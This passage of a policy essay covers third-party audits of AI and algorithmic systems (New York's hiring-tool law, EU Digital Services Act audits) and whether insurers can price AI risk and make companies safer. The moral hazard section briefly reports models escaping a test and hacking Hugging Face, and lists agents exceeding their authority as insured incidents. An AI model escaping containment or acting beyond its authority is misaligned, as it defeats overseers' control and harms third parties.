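The law changed some conduct, though not always as legislators had hoped. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that employers had stopped using AI hiring tools. This may have helped candidates whom a biased tool would have rejected, or it may have left them to be judged by biased recruiters whom nobody audits.

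Enforcement has become more likely in 2026. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October Levine said the city would focus on enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). The city council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*). Local Law 144 still sets no passing score for the audit, so a better-funded department can make employers publish a ratio of 0.70 but can't use that law to make them improve it.

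### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has created a far larger audit scheme, with a far more powerful regulator behind it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense (Google, 2025). The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. A platform that receives recommendations must publish what it did about them or explain why it did nothing.

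The scheme will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties (Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

Payment by the audited company does not always buy a clean report. In 2024 auditors reported at least one failure at every platform except Wikipedia, and in 2025 they gave negative overall opinions to 19 of 23 platforms, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, a magazine published by KPMG, one of the auditors. But a negative overall opinion can rest on very few failures. According to KPMG (2026), negative opinions made up 11% of all opinions in the first year and 6% in the second. The drop could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that auditors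 declined to give an opinion more often.

The auditors were much more cautious about the most important duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. The Act gives no benchmark for how much reduction is enough. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) examined all 19 reports from the first year and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. Only X received a negative opinion on these duties.

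X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation contributed to the risks. X declined to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. The next year it hired BDO, which followed its industry group's advice to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect this. Nobody outside the company can be sure, since X could change auditors for any reason, but auditors deciding how critical to be next year will have noticed that X replaced FTI after a critical audit.

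Auditors can justify withholding an opinion because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen, but this leaves no audit opinion where a regulator already suspects a problem. In the first year, auditors gave no opinion on some systemic-risk duties for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress for this reason. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

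A platform can also keep a critical auditor and ignore its findings. Pornhub has again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push them towards less safe sites and endanger their privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

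There are some signs that audits led to improvements. A Commission official told Bertuzzi (2024) that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting faults. But the official was praising the Commission's own scheme, and the effect of the audits is hard to separate from that of the investigations. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 rested on its own findings about transparency, after an investigation that began before the first audit reports appeared.

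### Ways of paying an auditor

Reformers usually propose changing who pays. There are several ways to do this, and each leaves some pressure on the auditor:

| Who chooses and pays | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company does both | ISO/IEC 42001, Local Law 144, the Digital Services Act | A critical auditor loses next year's contract |
| The company pays in full before it learns the result | Credit ratings under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general | The company can still go elsewhere next time |
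| The people who rely on the result pay | Credit ratings sold to investors | Everyone hopes that somebody else will pay, and people too poor to pay get no say |
| A central pool pays and an outsider assigns the auditor | The Gujarat experiment | The auditor can take a bribe or skip the work, unless somebody re-checks it |
| The state employs the auditors | Factory inspectors | Agencies may lack staff or come under political pressure |

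Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This fits the Gujarat result and suggests that a large AI developer would be harder to audit honestly than a small one, because the fee it pays matters more to the auditor.

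Making companies change auditors regularly is a popular remedy, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, and X's case shows that a company can want a change of auditor. It would be better to appoint an auditor for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and bar the company from dismissing it during the term or reappointing it afterwards. The auditor would have time to learn the business and couldn't win a renewal by pleasing the company. It might still hope for other work from the company, so the ban on rehiring would have to cover consulting as well.

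An auditor pool need not be expensive. If a re-check costs half as much as an audit, re-checking one audit in five adds 10% to the cost of auditing. It is harder to find someone whom both the companies and the public trust to assign the auditors.

### Payment, access, criteria and enforcement

These cases make it possible to say something about why audits fail, although none of them isolates a single cause.

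How auditors are paid clearly affects their honesty. In Gujarat, auditors had the same access and legal limits under the old and new rules, so these can't explain why false reports fell by 80%. But the new rules also introduced re-checks, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that better pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still file false reports.

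The European audits suggest that auditors' willingness to report failures depends on how specific the criteria are. The same firms, paid by the same clients, reported failures on specific duties but gave mild or no opinions on vague ones. Auditors had little to gain from disputing the meaning of "systemic risk" with a client. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some platforms defined their own benchmarks. New York, by contrast, prescribes a precise formula but sets no pass mark, so an auditor can apply the formula perfectly and still not reach a verdict.

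The auditor's access to evidence best explains the audit failure at PIP, the breast implant maker. Limited access also prevented FTI, which audited X, from confirming that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments. But access achieves little if the auditor doesn't use it, and TÜV, PIP's auditor, had never asked to see the company's invoices.

Whether companies behave better depends mostly on enforcement. Pollution in Gujarat fell where the regulator punished severely and hardly fell elsewhere. Most of the 32 employers in New York may have broken a law that nobody was likely to enforce against them. Pornhub's auditor has told the truth twice, but its reports have not led the company to check visitors' ages.

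Before changing who pays auditors, AI regulators should probably write requirements that a system can fail, then re-check a sample of audits and punish failures often enough that companies expect it. If the criteria are as vague as the duty to reduce systemic risk, even an auditor with no financial conflict will have little specific to test. Once failing an audit is expensive, companies will have more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and how auditors are paid will matter much more than it does in New York today.

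### A trial for AI audits

That ordering is a judgement, and a government could test it with a trial. The trial would need hundreds of similar systems, and there are too few frontier developers for that. Hiring tools would suit it well, and New York's department already has a law, a formula and a new research and analytics division.

The city could recruit 560 employers and set a pass mark of 0.80 for the trial. Every auditor would get the employer's raw records and the same instructions. The researchers would then randomly divide the employers into four groups of 140:

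| | No re-checks | The city re-checks one audit in five |
|---|---|---|
| Employer chooses and pays the auditor | Group A | Group B |
| City assigns the auditor and pays a flat fee from a pool | Group C | Group D |

The researchers would later recalculate every ratio from the raw records, without having warned the auditors, and count the audits that reported a pass when the true ratio was below 0.80. If 29% of audits in group A did this, the same share as in Gujarat, and 15% did in another group, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

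Within each group, the city would also tell a random half of the employers that it will investigate every failed audit. A year later the researchers would measure the ratios again and record how many employers had changed or dropped their tool. They should also check how well the people hired do their jobs, because an employer can raise its ratio by making the tool more random.

If group B is nearly as honest as group D, companies can keep choosing their own auditors, and the money should go into re-checks. If only groups C and D improve, the choice of auditor is the main problem, and California, Connecticut and Illinois should rewrite the laws that leave that choice to the company. If auditors in every group tell the truth but only the employers who expect an investigation fix their tools, the city should spend its money on investigators.

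## Can insurers price AI risk, and does insurance make companies safer?

An insurer that covers a vendor's AI agent has good reason to estimate the agent's risk accurately, but may not be able to. Even accurate pricing won't necessarily make companies safer, because careless vendors could simply pay the higher premium. An insurer could also get vendors to install good safeguards but still misjudge the premium and lose money.

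### Three exclusions for generative AI

Many American insurers build their general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage, on wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. (The office is also known as ISO but has nothing to do with the standards body.) Since January 2026 it has offered insurers three optional exclusions. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes them:

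| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

If the vendor's general liability policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse to pay the patient who had a heart attack after the hospital agent said to wait until Thursday. The exclusion matters less to the bank, because a false promise of a refund causes only financial loss, which these policies don't usually cover anyway.

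The words "arising out of" could make the exclusions very broad. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of a drawing that staff prepared with AI and then checked and approved. If an error in the drawing contributes to a collapse, the insurer may still argue that the exclusion applies. Nobody knows yet whether courts will agree. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said there had been no leading case, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

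Insurers quickly sought permission to use such exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of them in state filings by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These records only show what insurers may use, although the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes them as policies. A single insurer that files one form for six types of policy in 49 states could produce 294 records.

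Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings in early 2026, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The association explains that insurers often file a form to keep the option open, then use it only for some customers. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells the kind of cover that the exclusions remove.

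Regulators have rarely objected to the filings. Big "I" reports that just over 41% were approved and less than 1% were rejected, which suggests that many were still waiting for a decision. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports an approval rate above 80%, but only for Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

The filings show that many insurers want the option of not covering AI at their current premiums, but not that AI risk is impossible to price. Lyons (2026) recalls in *Arising Out of AI?* that about twenty years ago insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking, excluded it, and built a separate market for cyber insurance. Businesses could already buy cyber insurance when the Insurance Services Office changed its standard forms, but in August 2026 Rosanes reported that contractors had no equivalent replacement for AI coverage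 from insurers whose policies state regulators had approved.

### New policies for small firms

Some insurers are trying to fill the gap. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It covers the business's own losses and claims by others. The trigger is an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or giving wrong answers.

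Cowbell's examples are ordinary business accidents. An agent that pays suppliers misreads which invoices staff have approved and pays some twice, and one supplier goes bankrupt while holding the overpayment. An agent that writes quotes gets stuck in a loop, launching more agents and running up charges. A bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with last year's rates, and the clients sue for the penalties.

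Before selling the policy, Cowbell assesses how well the business can see what its agents do, how much authority they have and what controls limit them. It sells the policy through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis, which means state regulators don't approve the wording and prices in the usual way. Cowbell can therefore revise the policy quickly, but customers generally couldn't turn to a state guarantee fund if Cowbell failed.

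Larger firms have more choice. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched a cyber policy that explicitly covers AI incidents, with a limit of up to $10 million, for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. The startup Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If Harbor does cover that risk, it will have more at stake than a certifier that earns a commission.

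These launches show that some insurers believe they can price the risk. Their payouts over several years will be a better test of whether they can, because a low coverage limit protects an insurer even if it has got the price wrong. Cowbell's policy for small firms is a month old, which is too new to test this way.

### Rarer failures and larger losses

Trout and colleagues, who proposed the "insurance stack", think AI is becoming harder to insure because agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. Companies give more capable agents more important work, so an insurer can lose money even as agents make fewer mistakes. If the error rate halves but the average error costs ten times as much, the expected cost of claims rises fivefold.

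Some evidence suggests that AI failures are becoming rarer relative to use. AIUC, the startup that certifies agents and arranges their insurance, built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

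The evidence that losses are getting larger consists mostly of individual lawsuits. Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount in 2022. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions each. But with twenty times as much use, the largest loss would probably have grown even if the typical one hadn't. Claims data could show whether the typical loss has grown, which can't be determined from lawsuits alone.

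Insurers have priced new risks with little data before. American nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated once in 20,000. But reactors change slowly, while AI agents change fast. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Li's *The new liability surface of AI agents* adds that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice.

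Insurers must also tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. Suppose half the vendors in a market each cause £20,000 of claims a year and the other half £180,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each vendor at least £100,000 a year to cover its claims. The low-risk vendors won't pay that, so the insurer is left with customers who cost it £180,000 each. This problem, called adverse selection, also brought untrustworthy websites onto TRUSTe's certified list.

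### A thousand firms that share a model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3 million, so in most years the insurer pays between $7 million and $13 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. The insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year, but each year it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

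The difference matters because an insurer must hold capital for bad years. EU rules require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If losses are independent, the insurer needs about $19 million, which is $9 million more than it expects to pay in claims. With the shared model, it needs $990 million more than it expects to pay. If investors want a return of 10% a year on that extra capital, each firm's premium rises by $900 with independent losses and by $99,000 with the shared model. Expected claims are only $10,000 per firm, so the shared model brings the premium to $109,000, which no sensible firm would pay to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

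According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Suppose a third of the 1,000 firms use each company's model, and the models fail independently. The insurer must then be able to pay $333 million, which is still more than 17 times what it would need if every firm's loss were independent.

Real insurers fall in between, because many losses come from a vendor's own mistakes. But some failures are shared, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Trout and colleagues report estimates that put American losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

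For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's developer. This would make the vendor's policy affordable, but leave the vendor without cover if such a failure made everyone's agents fail at once. Insurers may well learn to price a vendor's own mistakes as they collect claims and test results. But nobody has shown that insurers can sell affordable cover for a fault in a shared model, and the advice to exclude it suggests that they can't yet.

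### What insurance does to a vendor's choices

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose a vendor has a 10% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm. For £40,000 a year it could hire someone to review risky transactions, which would cut the chance to 3%. Expected harm would fall from £100,000 to £30,000, so the reviewer is worth the money to society as a whole. Whether the vendor gains depends on its finances and its insurance:

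| The vendor's position | What the reviewer saves the vendor, on average | Is it worth £40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, £5 million in assets | £70,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, £200,000 in assets | £14,000 | No |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance at a premium that falls with the risk | £70,000 | Yes |

A fixed premium makes the rich vendor careless, and a £10,000 deductible hardly helps, because the reviewer would then save the vendor only £700. The poor vendor, which lawyers would call "judgment-proof", was already careless because it can't lose more than £200,000 and most of the harm would fall on the victims.

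*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a theory on this comparison. (Trout works for AIUC but says the company didn't fund the paper.) In this theory, insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections, discounts and conditions outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. That can happen only where something already stops companies from taking enough care. If the rich vendor buys insurance at an accurate premium, it just hires the reviewer it would have hired without insurance. Insurance makes the poor vendor safer, but the law would have to require the policy, because the vendor won't voluntarily pay for something that mostly protects other people.

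Oil drilling provides some evidence for this. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small firms polluted less when Texas began requiring drillers to have a form of insurance, which made it harder to use bankruptcy to avoid paying for environmental damage. The small firms also produced less oil, and the rule hardly affected most large firms, much as the theory predicts.

Trout lists other reasons for carelessness that insurers might correct. Companies in a race underinvest in safety research because rivals share the benefits. Founders may be overconfident. Some companies may expect the government to rescue them, a problem called charity hazard. The theory predicts that insurance will help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious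 cybercrimes. Within a year, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, though they did far less damage than Trout had in mind.

If this is right, much of today's AI insurance covers the risks where insurance can improve safety least. Cowbell and the insurers behind ElevenLabs' policy mainly cover everyday losses to businesses and their customers, who already have reason to complain or leave. Such policies may still be worth buying for their payouts.

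### Four catastrophes and one success

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often act as good regulators. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they describe insurers that failed to control moral hazard or coordinate, underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged box-ticking. Trout takes these doubts seriously and studies how insurers price four kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. These cases also help test whether insurers make anyone safer.

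Cyber insurance mostly supports those who doubt that insurance makes companies safer. While insurers were competing hard for customers, they had little power to insist on safeguards. After a wave of ransomware drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021, they could demand multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone as well as a password. Trout and colleagues think the wave would have been less severe if insurers had demanded this earlier. Insurers spread a useful safeguard, but only after heavy losses. Before its launch, Testudo promised customers an AI policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which suggests that competition may also make it hard for AI insurers to insist on safeguards.

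Cyber insurance also pays for only a small part of the damage. Trout and colleagues report that it covers 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach, and 1% to 10% of losses across the economy. The second figure is very rough. They also put total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, and the industry's $16 billion in premiums would cover less than 1% of that.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. Plants that did well in inspections paid lower premiums, and serious accidents became much rarer. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so we can't credit insurance with all of the improvement.

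An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to help its customers prepare for AI losses, just as an insurer that won't pay for a pandemic has no reason to help restaurants prepare for one. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the Insurance Services Office issued an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, most American courts that ruled on their claims sided with the insurers.

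After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew cover so abruptly that major building projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments stepped in. Insurers can ask clients to install stronger doors but have little influence over attackers. Trout and colleagues accept that criminal misuse of AI will be similarly hard to control.

The best evidence that insurers can improve safety comes from a routine risk, anaesthesia. American malpractice insurers gave confidential claims files to the anaesthesiologists' professional society, which studied what had gone wrong and recommended better practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project can't explain the whole improvement, because it began only in the mid-1980s and better equipment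 also helped. Cyber insurers, by contrast, were slow to share what they knew.

### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout prefers a narrow, deep insurance mandate, which would require a few major AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. A broad, shallow mandate would instead require many AI companies to carry modest insurance against everyday harm. Under the narrow mandate, a single specialised insurer would ideally cover all the developers, who would own it as a mutual.

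Trout's theory explains the preference. A broad mandate would concentrate on customers' everyday losses, where market pressure already encourages care, and modest coverage limits would be too low for harm that could bankrupt a developer. Competing insurers may cut prices and relax their demands to win business. A single insurer can't lose clients to a more lenient rival, and it can fund safety research because it would keep the savings. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single company, because a developer insured by its own captive would still be risking its own money, and nobody outside would have checked the risk.

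The proposal relies on insurers to price the risks they price worst. This weakness matters less if the insurer can inspect developers and refuse cover, because inspections can reduce harm even when the premium is only a guess. But an insurer that could stop a company from operating by refusing cover would have much the same power as a licensing authority, and the companies it inspects would own it. The nuclear mutual worked under a strong public regulator, and an AI mutual would probably need one too.

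### Harm that nobody can sue over

A liability insurer cares only about harm that its client might have to pay for. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected them won't sue, so the insurer has no reason to ask the employer for a better hiring tool. The same goes for harm spread thinly over millions of people, such as a slow loss of trust in the news.

Unclear law has a similar effect. Until courts settle whether the vendor, the bank or the model's developer is responsible for an agent's mistake, insurers can't tell whose premium should rise. If certified companies had legal protection, insurers would also expect to pay fewer claims and so would have less interest in those companies' safety.

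Trout finds that insurance works best with no-fault liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm whether or not it was careless. Lawyers then have less to argue about, and the insurer saves money mainly by preventing accidents. But legislators would have to introduce that rule, so insurance can't make up for their failure to decide who should pay.

### Paying for extreme losses

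Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. For comparison, they estimate that the United States lost roughly $150 billion from the September 2001 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19. They suggest combining several sources of money.

The developers' mutual would pay first, perhaps with the right to collect more from its members after an accident. American nuclear operators have such an arrangement. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, which gives each a strong reason to worry about the others' safety. But there are dozens of reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers, so each developer would owe a large share. Rivals would also be reluctant to let one another's inspectors in.

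Catastrophe bonds could add investors' money to the funds available for paying claims. Suppose investors put $200 million into a trust for three years and receive unusually high interest. If an AI failure causes more than $5 billion of insured losses in that time, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Investors like such bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually coincide with stock market crashes. An AI disaster might well cause a crash, so investors would probably demand more interest.

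Governments would cover the rest. After 2001 Congress set up a scheme in which the US government pays 80% of insurers' terrorism losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year across the programme. A similar guarantee for AI could stop insurers from abandoning the market after a disaster. Trout and colleagues fear that their withdrawal could turn about $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. But a free guarantee would encourage the charity hazard that insurance is supposed to correct, so the government should charge developers for it and make it conditional on safety inspections.

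Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a payout. Trout and colleagues hope that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes would help prevent extinction.

### Evidence on prices

To judge whether insurers can price AI risk, regulators should count policies instead of filings. They need to know how many policies exclude AI, how many explicitly cover it, and how much insurers have collected in premiums and paid in claims on those policies. Trout and colleagues want insurers to report much of this information.

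Researchers could then compare predictions with claims. Suppose insurers expect 1% of one group of vendors to make a claim within a year, and 2% of another group. With about 1,800 vendors in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A small insurer might need years to insure that many, and the agents would have changed by then, so insurers would have to pool their data.

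Insurers can't price the risk of a shared model failing by waiting for claims, because a failure that happens once in a century leaves almost no record. They should instead record which model each customer depends on. A regulator could then add up what the whole industry would owe if each of the three largest providers failed for a week, and check whether insurers have the money.

### Evidence on safety

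Claims alone can't show whether insurance makes companies safer, because exclusions and good lawyers also reduce claims. For a better test, researchers could recruit several hundred small firms that use similar agents and have no AI insurance, and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would stay uninsured for a year, the second would get a subsidised policy at a fixed premium, and the third would get the same cover with quarterly tests and a discount for good results. Independent testers would then count serious errors by every firm's agents, whether or not anyone had made a claim.

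If the firms with fixed premiums do worse than the uninsured firms, the difference is a measure of moral hazard. If the firms with tests and discounts do better than the uninsured firms, insurance has made them safer. If they do better than only the firms with fixed premiums, the tests and discounts have just offset the carelessness that insurance caused. No such trial can measure the effect on catastrophes, but inspectors could record how many dangerous faults they find at the major developers, and how many the developers fix, before and after a mandate.
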